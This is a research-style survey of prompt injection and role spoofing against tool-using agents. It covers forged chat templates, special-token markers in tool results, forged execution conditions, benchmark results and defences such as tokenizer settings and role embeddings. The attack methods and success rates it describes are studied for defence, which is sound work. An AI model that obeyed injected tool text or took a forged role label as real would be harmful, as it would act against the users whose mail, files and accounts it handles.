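# Context injection and forged execution conditions in tool-using language models

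## How a tool-using model receives its input

A large language model is a program that continues text. Software first splits the text into tokens (words, parts of words and symbols), and the model then generates more tokens one at a time. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop in which it can call tools, such as a web search, a mailbox or a command line, and read the results. The runtime, which many developers call a harness, is the ordinary program around the model that assembles its input, runs its tool calls and returns the results. The context is all the text that the model receives at one step: instructions, user messages, tool descriptions, tool results, memory and history.

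A model's only sources of information are its trained weights and its context. It receives information about who is asking, what a tool returned, whether the last action worked and what the user decided yesterday as text in the context, and some of that text comes from people the user has never met. Context injection means inserting text into the context that the user and the developer did not intend the model to treat as instructions or trusted fact.

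### One turn of the loop

Suppose a user asks an assistant with access to a mailbox and a calendar to read the latest email and add the meeting to the calendar. The email is from a colleague, Dana, who proposes a project review on Thursday at two o'clock in Room 4. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested agents on almost the same task, except that if the email named no specific time and place, the agent was supposed to only save a note about it.

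The runtime first gathers the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far, stored notes about the user and a description of each tool. The model learns about the tools only from these descriptions. According to Hugging Face's guide *Tool use*, the important parts of a description are the function's name, its stated purpose and the names and types of its arguments. The function's code does not enter the prompt.

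A formatting step, the chat template, joins these pieces into one stream of tokens, and the model continues the stream. In the example, the model writes a request to call the mail tool for the newest message. It cannot run the tool itself, so the runtime reads the request, runs the tool, and appends both the request and the result to the history. The result is text, like everything else in the history.

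The runtime then sends the whole text, which now includes Dana's email, through the model again, so the model can write a calendar request with a title, a time and a room. The runtime creates the event and appends the calendar's confirmation to the text. On a third pass, the model writes a reply telling the user that the meeting is in the calendar. The model's only evidence that the event exists is the confirmation text in its input.

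Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). The host is the AI application, its clients connect it to servers, and the servers supply tools and data (Model Context Protocol, *Architecture*, 2026). Each tool has a unique name and a schema, a machine-readable description of its arguments. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) classes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can invoke them. The host requests a server's list of tools and passes on the model's calls by name.

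The current version of the Model Context Protocol, dated 28 July 2026, removed sessions. Every request now carries its own protocol version and capabilities. A server that must keep track of something between calls issues a handle, a reference that the model reads in one result and passes back as an argument in a later call. The release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) recommends this arrangement because the model can see the handle. As a result, some bookkeeping that used to be part of the connection now passes through the context. The main software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month. The standard covers only the exchange itself and leaves each application to decide how to manage the context it receives.

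### Who can write to the context

By the second pass, the context in the example holds these items.

| Part of the context | In the example | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | The assistant manages mail and calendar | The developer |
| Tool descriptions | What the mail and calendar tools do, and their arguments | The developer, or whoever runs the MCP server |
| User request | Read the latest email, add the meeting | The user |
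| Memory | A note that meetings last half an hour by default | The runtime and the model; indirectly, anyone whose text shaped the note |
| History | The model's own request to read the mailbox | The model and the runtime |
| Tool result: message details | Message number, time of arrival | Mostly the mail service |
| Tool result: message body | Dana's proposal | Anyone who has the address |

*ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical test for finding the exposed rows. An injection point is a free-text field that outsiders can write to and that the agent later reads during its task. The body of an email or a comment qualifies, but an ID or a timestamp does not. The paper's attacker can change the content of these fields but cannot access the user's request, the system instructions, the tools' code or the model.

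Researchers disagree about which inputs to trust. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, trust the runtime, the system prompt and the tool schemas, but not emails, webpages, shared documents, database records or stored notes from outside sources, even when a legitimate tool delivers them. Weng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, count six surfaces through which hostile text can enter: tool descriptions, tool results, retrieved documents, memory, installed skills (packaged instructions that an agent loads for a kind of task) and messages from other agents. Trusting tool descriptions, as Zhang and colleagues do, is reasonable for an agent whose developer wrote every tool, but hard to defend for one that connects to MCP servers run by strangers.

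### One stream with labels in it

The runtime gives each message a role that labels its source as the system, the user, the assistant (the model itself) or a tool. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares how the large providers' interfaces represent these roles. OpenAI's older interface has a separate message type for tool results. Its newer interface and Google's both use paired items for the call and its output. Anthropic's interface returns a tool result inside a user message, as a structured block with its own type, so a tool's text can be in a user message and still have a tool's standing.

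All of these structures end up as one sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that a chat model only continues such a sequence. The template is the fixed format that turns labelled messages into the sequence and marks where each message starts and who sent it. Formats differ even between models tuned from the same base model. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), a comparison across model families, therefore lists the markers model by model and describes them as entirely different sequences for the same logical role. The template usually ends by opening an assistant message, which cues the model to answer. Without that cue, Hugging Face warns, a model may continue the user's message instead.

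Modern templates use special tokens as markers. These are reserved entries in the model's vocabulary that only the template should be able to produce. Plain text markers would be easy to forge, since anyone could type them into an email. If an email contains the same characters as a special token, the tokenizer breaks them into several ordinary tokens, so the model receives different input even though the two look identical on a screen.

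Edelman and colleagues point out that a model could in principle identify the source of any passage by finding the most recent special token and reading the role written after it, and that a transformer (the standard architecture of language models) with two layers is enough to do this. But training does not force the model to learn this rule. In ordinary conversations users write short requests and tools return data, so a model that identifies the source by style is also right in nearly every case. The two methods give different answers only when style and label disagree, which is the situation an attacker creates. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, conclude from experiments on forged roles that models tend to go by style rather than the label.

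### The context as a formula

Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, write the context at step $t$ as

$$c_t = (p_t, d_t, k, h_t)$$

Here $p_t$ is the user's prompt, $d_t$ is external data such as tool output, $k$ is fixed stored knowledge, and $h_t$ is the history of interactions. On the second pass of the example, $p_t$ is the request about the meeting, $d_t$ is Dana's email, and $h_t$ is the exchange up to that point. System instructions and tool descriptions have no symbol of their own and fit best under $k$.

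The model is then a map $M: C \to \Delta(A)$ that gives each context a probability distribution over sequences of actions. For simplicity, we assume the agent carries out the most probable sequence, though real systems often sample from the distribution. The action produces a new context, $c_{t+1} = F(c_t, a_t)$, and the loop begins again.

Zhang and colleagues add a symbol that brings out the weak spot. They write $o$ for the state of the outside world, meaning the actual inbox, calendar and files, and describe one iteration as

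$$T(c, o) = (T_{\text{int}}(a, c),\ T_{\text{ext}}(a, o)), \quad a = T_{\text{LLM}}(c)$$

$T_{\text{ext}}$ changes the world, and $T_{\text{int}}$ appends the results to the context $c$. The model, $T_{\text{LLM}}$, takes only $c$ as input. The state of the calendar is part of $o$, so it affects the model's choice only through text in $c$. If that text misreports the calendar, the model can call another tool to check, but the result of that call is also text in $c$.

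In this notation, an attacker replaces $c_t$ with $c^* = c_t \oplus \delta$, where $\delta$ is the attacker's addition, to make the model more likely to take an action that the genuine context would not have justified. Patlan and colleagues call these attacks context manipulation and classify them by the component that $\delta$ enters. Adding $\delta$ to $p_t$ is direct prompt injection, adding it to $d_t$ is indirect prompt injection, and adding it to $h_t$ is memory injection, which can persist after the conversation ends.

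### Planted instructions and planted facts

The attacker can add an instruction, such as a sentence in Dana's email directing the assistant to send the rest of the mailbox to another address. The attacker can also add a false statement that contains no instruction, such as that the calendar call has failed, that the user approved the change earlier, or that today is Friday. The agent then makes a mistake because its premise is false, even though its reasoning is correct.

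A forged execution condition is a false statement in the context about the circumstances of the model's action, such as who is speaking, whether a call failed, what time it is or what was decided earlier. The phrase is a descriptive label, not an established term. Papers use "role spoofing" for text from one role, usually a tool, that passes for text from another, usually the user. They use "tool-stream injection" for tampering with what tools return, and "context manipulation" for Patlan and colleagues' wider class. The closest term is "condition injection", one of eight attack types in Weng and colleagues' benchmark, in which the agent treats a fabricated condition or prerequisite as true and follows the wrong branch of its task. In the email example, the agent might save a note when it should have created an event.

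The categories overlap. A forged user message usually carries an instruction, but the instruction has authority only because of a false claim about who wrote it. Many false statements in a context are not forged conditions. If Dana gives the wrong room, the agent will enter the wrong room, but nobody has misrepresented the circumstances in which it acts.

This distinction matters when building a defence, because a false fact often lacks the recognisable form of an instruction hidden in an email. Nor can the agent disregard tool output. Weng and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to pay the latest electricity bill, when the amount and the account number appear only in the bill. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that adapts its attacks to the defence being tested, found that attacks succeeded far more often on requests like this one, which leave details or actions to be determined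 by material an attacker can reach. Hostile text could then pass as data relevant to the task, and even strong content filters let much more of it through.

### Indirect prompt injection and the instruction hierarchy

When developers began to discuss prompt injection in 2022, they mostly had in mind a person typing into an application to override its instructions. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker could instead plant instructions in a webpage, an email or a code repository and wait for somebody else's application to retrieve them. They named this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat (then running on GPT-4), code-completion tools and their own test applications. Those systems are now dated, but the observation that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions has held up better. Because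 of that blurring, processing a retrieved page comes to resemble running a stranger's code.

In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed a remedy in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues). They compared the language models of the time to an operating system in which every program runs with full privileges. *The Instruction Hierarchy* ranks the developer's system message first, the user's message second and tool outputs last. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits the higher-ranked ones. For example, if a developer sets up a car-sales bot and a customer asks it to speak Spanish, the bot should speak Spanish. The model should ignore a lower-ranked instruction that conflicts with the higher-ranked ones or is unrelated to them, or refuse if it cannot otherwise proceed. The rule for tool outputs is stricter, and the model should ignore every instruction in them.

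They trained a second model to plant distracting instructions in search results, then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI has since replaced, to answer as it would have without them. Defence against attempts to extract the system message improved by 63%. Resistance to jailbreaks, which the training data did not include, rose by more than 30%, but the model also refused some harmless requests. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a later version with five levels and reports finding no published training recipe with more than three or four. In an August 2026 summary of providers' policies, He and colleagues wrote that OpenAI ranked root, system, developer and user instructions and gave tool outputs no authority by default, and that Anthropic had a related order for Claude but said explicitly that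 it was not strict.

Under this rule, the assistant should forward a message if the user asks it to, but not if the same words appear in Dana's email. The decision depends entirely on the source, so the runtime must attach the correct label and the model must act on that label. He and colleagues identify correct labeling as an assumption behind both the hierarchy and the automatic reviewers that approve or block an agent's actions. If the label is wrong or the model doesn't act on it, the hierarchy helps the attacker, because a model that reliably obeys its user will reliably obey a convincing imitation of the user. Edelman and colleagues define role spoofing as an attack that exploits the hierarchy in this way, whereas older attacks tried to make the model ignore it.

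Ye and colleagues say that a model should incorporate tool text but never obey it. This rule does not protect against false facts. A model that incorporates a false report that the calendar call has failed can be misled without obeying any instruction.

### InjecAgent and AgentDojo

Two benchmarks from 2024 established the usual way to measure these attacks. Both report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, but they measure it differently.

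*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) pairs each of 17 user cases with each of 62 attacker cases, making 1,054 tests. A user case consists of a request, the tool call it requires and a template of the tool's reply, with a gap for the attacker case in a field that an outsider could fill in. In one user case, a patient asks for reviews of a dentist, and the attacker controls the text of a review. Thirty of the attacker cases aim at direct harm, such as a payment or an unlocked door, and 32 aim at stealing data.

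The test begins after the agent has made the right first call and received the poisoned tool response. For direct harm, the attack succeeds if the agent's next action is the harmful call. For data theft, the agent must first fetch the private data, with GPT-4 simulating the tool's response, and then send it to the attacker. Agent replies that the scoring program cannot parse are excluded, because a garbled answer is not evidence that the agent resisted. In these historical results, the basic attacks succeeded 24% of the time against GPT-4 with a general-purpose agent prompt and 7% of the time against a version tuned for tool calls. The test also leaves out much of the agent loop, since the agent never has to plan the steps that lead to the poisoned text or finish the user's task.

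*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in four simulated environments, which cover office work, the messaging service Slack, travel booking and banking. Each environment has a state that tools can read and change, such as an inbox, a calendar or account balances. A test case pairs a user task with an injection task, which is the attacker's goal, and places the attacker's text where the agent will read it while doing the user task. The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 such pairs. For each run, one small program inspects the environment's state to check whether the user's task is complete, and another does the same for the attacker's. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an attack that misleads the agent might also mislead the judge.

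They report three figures:

- benign utility, the share of user tasks that the agent solves with no attack present;
- utility under attack, the share of pairs in which it solves the user's task without doing anything for the attacker;
- targeted attack success rate, the share of pairs in which the attacker's goal comes about.

In 2024, every model solved fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attack, and the attacks succeeded against the best agents in fewer than 25% of cases. More capable models were often easier to attack, in part because weaker ones tried to follow the attacker's instructions but failed to complete the task. A low attack success rate can therefore mean either that a model rejected the attacker's instructions or that it could not carry them out.

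Results from different years are not directly comparable either. *SecOPD* (2026) used a later version with 949 pairs, in which the office suite had grown from 240 pairs to 560 and the other suites were unchanged. It also scored success on the user's task and success for the attacker separately, so one run could count towards both.

Later researchers have found faults in the design. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that the attacker's text sometimes overwrites information the user's task requires, such as the details of a bill, so the agent fails because the task has become impossible. The review *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) criticises pass-or-fail scoring and attack templates that ignore the task. *AutoDojo* gives evidence that fixed templates matter, because attack success rates rose against many defences that had looked strong once the attack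 text could adapt to the defence. Debenedetti and colleagues had warned of this and designed their framework to accept new attacks, but much of the later literature ran it with the ones supplied.

Weng and colleagues also object that AgentDojo's requests already spell out the action the user wants. This is a little harsh, since one of its banking tasks is to pay a bill whose amount appears only in a file. Their stronger objection is that AgentDojo puts injected text only in tool results, so a good score is no evidence about tampered tool descriptions, memory or messages from other agents.

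## Tool output that imitates the user or the system

Suppose the newest message in the mailbox comes from a stranger instead of Dana, and its body asks the assistant to forward the last ten emails to an outside address. The runtime labels the whole body as a tool result, so a model that relied on the label would treat the request as data. The stranger needs the model to attribute the request to the user. Edelman and colleagues distinguish two kinds of cue that can cause this, content cues (the style and meaning of the text) and structure cues (the strings around it). An attacker can forge both in one email. If the strings resemble the end of a tool result and the start of a user message, the model may respond as though a new speaker had begun.

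### Text that sounds like a user

Ye and colleagues provide the best evidence that content alone can mislead a model. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, to measure how the model represents a passage before it answers. They wrapped identical passages of web text in five role labels (system, user, assistant, tool and the model's own reasoning) and trained the probes to recover the label. Because the text was the same under every label, the probes could learn only how the label affects the activations.

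They then tested whether the models relied on a text's label or its style when the two disagreed. They labelled user messages from 200 real conversations as tool output and ran the probes. In four open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), the probes put the probability that the text came from the user at 76 to 88%, and the probability that it came from a tool at no more than 20%.

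A further experiment linked the probe readings to behaviour. Ye and colleagues had an agent summarise a webpage that contained a request to upload a file of secrets. They kept the request constant and varied the text around it in 212 ways. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent uploaded the file 2% of the time when the probes rated the request least user-like and 70% of the time when they rated it most user-like. Some variations only stated who had written the request, without imitating the chat template, and even these could shift the probe readings.

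That is a correlation, but a related attack provides causal evidence. It attached a forged version of the model's own reasoning to harmful chat requests. When a second model rephrased the forgery, keeping its argument but removing the target's characteristic writing style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The targets were OpenAI's o4-mini, GPT-5 family and gpt-oss models, which are no longer the company's strongest.

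### Copying the chat template

Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) also forged structure in *ChatInject*. They delivered each malicious instruction inside a tool result in two forms. One was plain text with an attention-grabbing preface. The other put the same words into the target model's chat template, so the preface looked like a system message and the instruction like a user message. The attacker had the same access in both cases.

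On AgentDojo, the plain-text attacks succeeded 5.18% of the time on average across six open-weight models, and the forged templates 32.05% of the time. On InjecAgent, the two averages were 15.13% and 45.90%. When the forgery contained an invented conversation between a user and an assistant, the InjecAgent average reached 52.33%. The attack also tended to keep models from completing the user's task. On AgentDojo, for instance, the share of user tasks that Kimi-K2 completed under attack fell from 71.5% to 35.0%.

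Individual results vary widely around these averages. On AgentDojo, gpt-oss-120b's rate rose from 0.3% to 51.4%, while on InjecAgent, Grok-2's rose only from 16.5% to 17.7%. Chang and colleagues suggest that Grok-2's template has only a light separator between roles, so text that imitates it carries less authority. That can be only part of the explanation, because Grok-2's rate tripled on AgentDojo.

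They also attacked GPT-4o, Grok-3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose makers do not publish their templates, by borrowing templates from open models. The borrowed templates often worked better than plain text, though most did worse against Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo. Newer models have since replaced all three. Warnings in the prompt, delimiters around tool output and repetition of the user's request gave little protection in tests on Qwen3-235B and Grok-3. Filtering out exact copies of the template would not be enough either, because slightly altered copies still outperformed plain text on the three models they tested.

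*ChatInject* shows that an imitated template has a strong effect, but not which part of the template causes it. Wrapping an instruction in a template changes the visible text and may also change which tokens the model receives.

### The same characters as different tokens

The server's settings determine whether a marker typed into an email breaks up into ordinary tokens. In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) found that vLLM, a common program for running open-weight models, turned a marker typed inside a tool result into the real special token. (Their first author is not the Zhan of InjecAgent.) The standard fix is an option in Hugging Face's tokenizers that breaks such a marker into ordinary tokens. The special token and the ordinary tokens decode to the same characters, so a log of the conversation looks the same either way.

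This let them change the tokens while holding every byte of the text constant. They compared three conditions on InjecAgent:

- Reserved, in which the forged markers reach the model as special tokens;
- Split, in which the same markers reach it as ordinary tokens;
- Matched, which keeps the special tokens but breaks up ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result until the prompt has as many tokens as under Split.

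They needed Matched because splitting the markers also adds between 7 and 33 tokens, and an unusual division of the text could change a model's behaviour by itself. Their main measure, the identity gap, is

$$\Delta = \text{ASR}(\text{Matched}) - \text{ASR}(\text{Split})$$

where ASR is the attack success rate. For direct-harm attacks on the model GLM-4.5, the gap is 71.1 − 11.1 = 60.0 percentage points. The two prompts have the same text and the same length in tokens, and differ only in whether the forged markers are special tokens.

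| Model | Matched | Split | No template | Gap, direct harm | Gap, data theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% | 58.2 | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% | 60.0 | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% | 58.6 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% | 8.1 | 0.5 |

The table shows success rates for direct harm on 400 cases per model, with gaps calculated from unrounded figures. On three of the four model families, success rates were 39 to 66 percentage points lower without the special tokens. On Llama-3.1 and Seed-OSS, the split template succeeded less often than the same instruction with no template. The extra tokens made little difference, since the rates for Matched and Reserved were within 1.7 points of each other on every model. Zhan and colleagues also moved the extra tokens right next to the markers to test whether the disturbance there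 explained the result. The gap on Llama-3.1 shrank in one of these tests but stayed above 40 points.

Qwen3-8B is the exception. Its gap was 8.1 points for direct harm and indistinguishable from zero for data theft, because the split template still worked. The attack on this model depended on how the markers looked. A small spelling change that kept their length and token count the same reduced the attack's success by 39 points, compared with less than 10 on the other models.

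Qwen3-8B writes out its reasoning before it acts. With this reasoning switched off, the split template's success rate fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, while the versions with special tokens did slightly better, which widened the gap to 49.8 points. Zhan and colleagues infer that a special token triggers the response directly, whereas without one the model has to work out from the text that a new turn has begun.

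To find where the effect arises, the researchers replaced only the input vector for each forged marker and left the token sequence unchanged. On both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the attack stayed at or near full strength when they used the vector of an unrelated special token. It weakened when they used the average of the vectors for the ordinary tokens that spell out the marker, and on Llama-3.1 its success rate fell from 98.2% to 58.4%. Training seems to create the effect. In three pairs of models, the instruction-tuned version favoured special tokens more than the untuned version did, which is consistent with special tokens appearing only at genuine boundaries during this tuning.

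The gap is smaller in complete agent tasks. On 409 AgentDojo pairs, it was 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 points for Qwen3-32B. One reason is that the forged template succeeds less often in these tasks, so its success rate has less room to fall.

### What the tokenizer fix leaves open

These results are a reason for anyone who runs an open-weight model to use the option that breaks up typed markers, but the option acts only on tokens that the model's configuration declares special. Many configurations declare the tokens that mark tool calls and tool results as ordinary additions to the vocabulary, and the option leaves those intact. Zhan and colleagues examined the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face and found 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. In 33 of them, which cover 255 of the 400 models, the option misses tool-protocol tokens that an attacker could write into a message.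 A forgery built only from such tokens is weaker than a forged system message, but the tokens still added 9.4 to 19.9 points on the four models tested.

They propose a stricter method, in which the runtime tokenizes text from outsiders separately, without searching it for special tokens. The runtime must therefore track which text came from outside. The method has little effect on harmless text, and changed no tokens in 545 harmless AgentDojo tool outputs.

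The defence is also far from sufficient. When the attacker could try more than a hundred respellings of the markers on separate practice cases and keep the best, the defence lowered direct-harm success by only 1.6 to 12.2 points. On GLM-4.5, success fell from 72.0% to 70.4%. Some ordinary tokens evidently affect a model much as special ones do. The defence stops the simplest version of the attack, but the 60-point gaps overstate its protection against an attacker who adapts.

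### Comparing injected requests with genuine ones

Edelman and colleagues tested newer, closed models, and they changed what to measure. A low attack success rate is no evidence that a model keeps track of roles if the agent would have refused or failed the same request from the user. They therefore had the user make the same kinds of request openly, after the agent had finished its original task, and took the ratio

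$$R = \frac{\text{success rate when a tool result contains the request}}{\text{success rate when the user makes the request}}$$

A ratio near 100% means the source of the request made almost no difference. The test used more than one hundred randomly chosen pairs of tasks per model, all from AgentDojo's office suite.

| Model | User asks | Tool result asks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 103.6% |
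| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 92.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63.1% |

Claude Opus 5 shows why the ratio is the right measure here. Attacks on it succeeded 29.7% of the time, less than half the rate for Gemini 3 Pro. But Opus 5 carried out these tasks for the real user just as rarely, so its low rate is not evidence that it detected the forgery. (Its ratio exceeds 100% by less than the margin of error, and Edelman and colleagues doubt that the model is really more likely to comply with attackers than with users.) The plain success rate is still the figure to use for estimating damage, because a model that refuses dangerous requests from everybody does less harm. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all released newer models than these.

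Some of AgentDojo's attack tasks are obviously malicious, which complicates the comparison. Edelman and colleagues therefore built a simpler testbed in which the user's and attacker's tasks come from the same pool of 24, covering bank accounts, calendars, documents, email and climate control. Every task requires the agent to read something and then make one specific tool call. Without an attack, every model made the correct call more than 95% of the time. Under attack, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 did the attacker's task in every case, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in more than 98% of cases, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 72.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did not show the same partial resistance on AgentDojo, where its ratio was 96.3%.

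These figures assume a permissive threat model. The attacker could place any characters in a tool result, and the runtime passed them on without escaping, or rewriting, quotation marks, line breaks and similar characters that have a function in the surrounding format. AgentDojo normally escapes them, so the results are not comparable with ordinary AgentDojo scores. The attacker could not produce real special tokens, because the tokenizer still broke up typed markers.

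Edelman and colleagues repeated the test under stricter conditions. With AgentDojo's default format, the ratio for GPT-5.4 was 86.6%, but the attack did not succeed against Claude Opus 5. When tool results were in JSON with line breaks and quotation marks escaped, the ratios were 82.6% for GPT-5.4 and 83.6% for Opus 5. Escaping therefore helps in some combinations of model and format but is not reliable in general.

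### Why training against one cue leaves the other

To see which cues a model uses to identify who is speaking, Edelman and colleagues tested that ability separately from everything else an agent does. In their "who said what" test, they show the model a conversation, pick a few words that occur in it once, and ask the model, yes or no, whether the message containing those words was a tool result.

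One version of the test pastes several real messages, with their natural style, into a single message, so the content is misleading but there are no forged markers. The other version fills every message with random web text, which gives no hint of a speaker, and adds forged markers. Gemini 3.6 Flash was rarely wrong about misleading content but failed on forged markers. GPT-5.4 was wrong more often about misleading content than about forged markers. The results changed with the wording of the question, so they are better evidence that models use both cues than of how much any one model relies on each.

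A small mathematical model explains how such a mixture can survive training. Edelman and colleagues constructed a transformer with two layers that decides whether the preceding message came from the user or a tool. Let $D_u(x)$ and $D_t(x)$ be the probabilities of a token $x$ in user messages and in tool messages. Each token then has a content score

$$\ell(x) = \log \frac{D_u(x)}{D_t(x)}$$

which is positive for tokens that are more typical of users. The first layer averages the scores of nearby tokens into a summary $C$. The second looks up the most recent role word that follows a message boundary and assigns it a value $r$, which is $+1$ for the user and $-1$ for a tool. Somewhat simplified, the network then computes

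$$z = (1-w)\,C + w\,r$$

and chooses the user if $z$ is positive and the tool if it is negative. The weight $w$ sets how much structure counts against content. Another weight, $\eta$, between 0 and 1, sets how much a counterfeit boundary counts when the network looks up $r$. With $w = 1$ and $\eta = 0$ the network identifies every speaker correctly, whatever the attacker writes. With $w = 1$ and $\eta = 1$ it accepts whichever role the latest boundary announces, real or forged.

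Suppose that developers train this network on tool messages written in a user's style and reward it for still identifying them as tool messages. Raising $w$ corrects the mistakes. But if the training conversations contain no counterfeit boundaries, every value of $\eta$ produces the same output, so the reward does not favor lowering it. Edelman and colleagues prove only that the training data do not rule out these particular weights, not that training finds them.

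They then trained small two-layer networks to see what happens in practice. The networks first learned from conversations of which 90% had no markers and 10% had markers made of ordinary tokens, a rough stand-in for text from the internet. They then learned from properly labelled conversations with special tokens. After this, the networks resisted forged structure but made errors on misleading content. Further training against misleading content corrected those errors, but the networks then accepted forged structure. An attack that combined forged structure with misleading content worked both before and after this further training, with only a small drop in success.

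A full-sized model showed the same separation, though not the same reversal. The open-weight Qwen3.5-27B began with no correct answers on either kind of attack in the "who said what" test. After fine-tuning against misleading content, it answered every unseen attack of that kind correctly, but it still scored 0% on forged markers in Qwen's own format and 36.2% on forged markers in other formats. A second copy, fine-tuned against forged markers, scored 100% on those and still 0% on misleading content. A developer who trains and tests a model on the same family of injections would therefore see a perfect score and miss its weakness to the other family.

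### Style, tags or special tokens

Researchers disagree about what gives a forged message its authority. Ye and colleagues attribute it mainly to style, while Zhan and colleagues attribute it to the special token on most of the models they tested. In *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, Deng, Wu and colleagues (2026) hold that any text shaped like a tag is enough. Their automated search for forged templates also exposed about 70 vulnerabilities in 942 commercial agents.

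Deng and colleagues base this on an experiment with Qwen3-8B. They selected cases in which the forged template succeeded and a plain instruction failed, altered the template, and measured the probability that the model would make the attacker's tool call. Splitting the special tokens into single characters lowered the probability only from 100.00% to 99.99%, but removing the brackets around the markers lowered it to 0.05%. They concluded that the attack depends on tag-like syntax and does not need specific tokens.

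Zhan and colleagues can explain most of the conflict. When they let Qwen3-8B run normally, splitting the markers into single characters lowered the attack's success rate by 54 points. When they instead measured a probability, as Deng and colleagues had, the change almost vanished. That probability was above 99% in every selected case, too close to its maximum to show that the attack had weakened. On Llama-3.1-8B, where it was not so close, the same measure fell by 40 points. Their version of the measurement, which makes the model start a tool call and then compares the names of the available tools, may differ in detail from the original, but the finding that tokens make no difference still looks like an artefact of the measure.

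Removing the brackets has a real effect, and this agrees with Zhan and colleagues' finding that the appearance of the markers accounted for most of the attack's success on the same model. Deng and colleagues were right that visible form is important on Qwen3-8B, but they were wrong to generalise from that model, which turns out to be unusual.

The results of Ye and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies measured different things. Ye and colleagues left the genuine tool label in place and measured how well it restrained text written in a user's style. Zhan and colleagues held the style constant and measured the effect of adding a special token. Style can override a genuine label, and a forged special token can still have an effect of its own. The evidence does contradict the strong claim that models rely on style alone. In the "who said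 what" test, forged markers misled models even when the text was random and so had no style to imitate. Ye and colleagues' own experiments also count against that claim, since plain statements about the sender worked too.

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open-weight models conflicting instructions about matters such as where to save a file, with no attacker involved. They kept the wording fixed and changed how each instruction arrived. In tasks that involved calling tools or writing files, every model followed an operator's policy less often when it was in the real system message than when the same text, with the same written label, was in a user message. The differences ranged from 6 to 49 points. The order of the instructions also had a large effect, which varied between model families. A genuine system role is evidently a weak signal in these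 models, which helps explain why a forged one can compete with it. By a keyword count, at most 2.92% of the replies that chose between two conflicting instructions mentioned the conflict or hedged.

Studies still disagree about how well forged markers made of ordinary tokens work. Such markers lost most of their effect on Llama-3.1, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS, yet Edelman and colleagues used only ordinary tokens and came close to complete success against newer closed models. They suggest that the earlier attack was less well implemented. The success of the respelling search supports this explanation, but the models and forgeries also differed. Researchers outside the companies cannot settle the question by repeating the fixed-bytes experiment on a hosted model that accepts only text, because the experiment requires choosing the tokens.

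### Remedies in training and architecture

Edelman and colleagues accept that training models on forged roles may defeat the attacks they describe. But their fine-tuning results suggest that the training would have to include both kinds of cue, and that it might still miss a kind nobody has thought of. Ye and colleagues also object that if a model learns to recognise known attacks without learning who is speaking, it must treat every suspicious-looking request with caution, including those that really come from the user.

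Other proposals help the model identify where text came from. At present, the role appears only at the start of a message, and the model has to keep track of it from there. Edelman and colleagues describe two proposals for role embeddings, one by Wu and colleagues and one by Panickssery and Ackerman. Role embeddings add a signal for the role to every token, so all the text in a tool result would be marked as tool output, whatever characters it contained. Wang and colleagues propose a related method that leaves gaps in the position numbering between messages, so that the model can detect where a message really begins and ends.

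*Multi-Stream LLMs* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and replaces the single sequence with parallel streams for the system instructions, the user's text and the model's own output. Each stream has its own position count and a learned vector that identifies it, and at every step the model can attend to what has already appeared in the others. A forged boundary typed into the user's stream cannot move the words after it into the system's stream, but the model can still obey them.

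Su and colleagues trained small versions, based on Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, and compared them with models trained on the same material in one sequence. None of the models saw attacks in training, so the comparison measures the effect of separation by itself. On one test of indirect injection, attack success fell from 76.0% to 42.2% for the larger model and from 80.7% to 41.9% for the smaller. On Gandalf, where an attacker can keep trying to extract a single secret, attack success stayed above 95% for both. Su and colleagues acknowledge that their models are small and had very little training by current standards.

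Edelman and colleagues point out that none of these architectural studies tested forged special tokens, so the results do not yet show whether the architectures resist attacks that rely mainly on structure. The experiments with separate streams also had no stream for tools. They put the attacker's text in the user's stream and tested whether it could override the system's instructions. An agent faces a different problem when a stranger emails it a request for something the user might plausibly have wanted.

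## False reports about errors, time and setting

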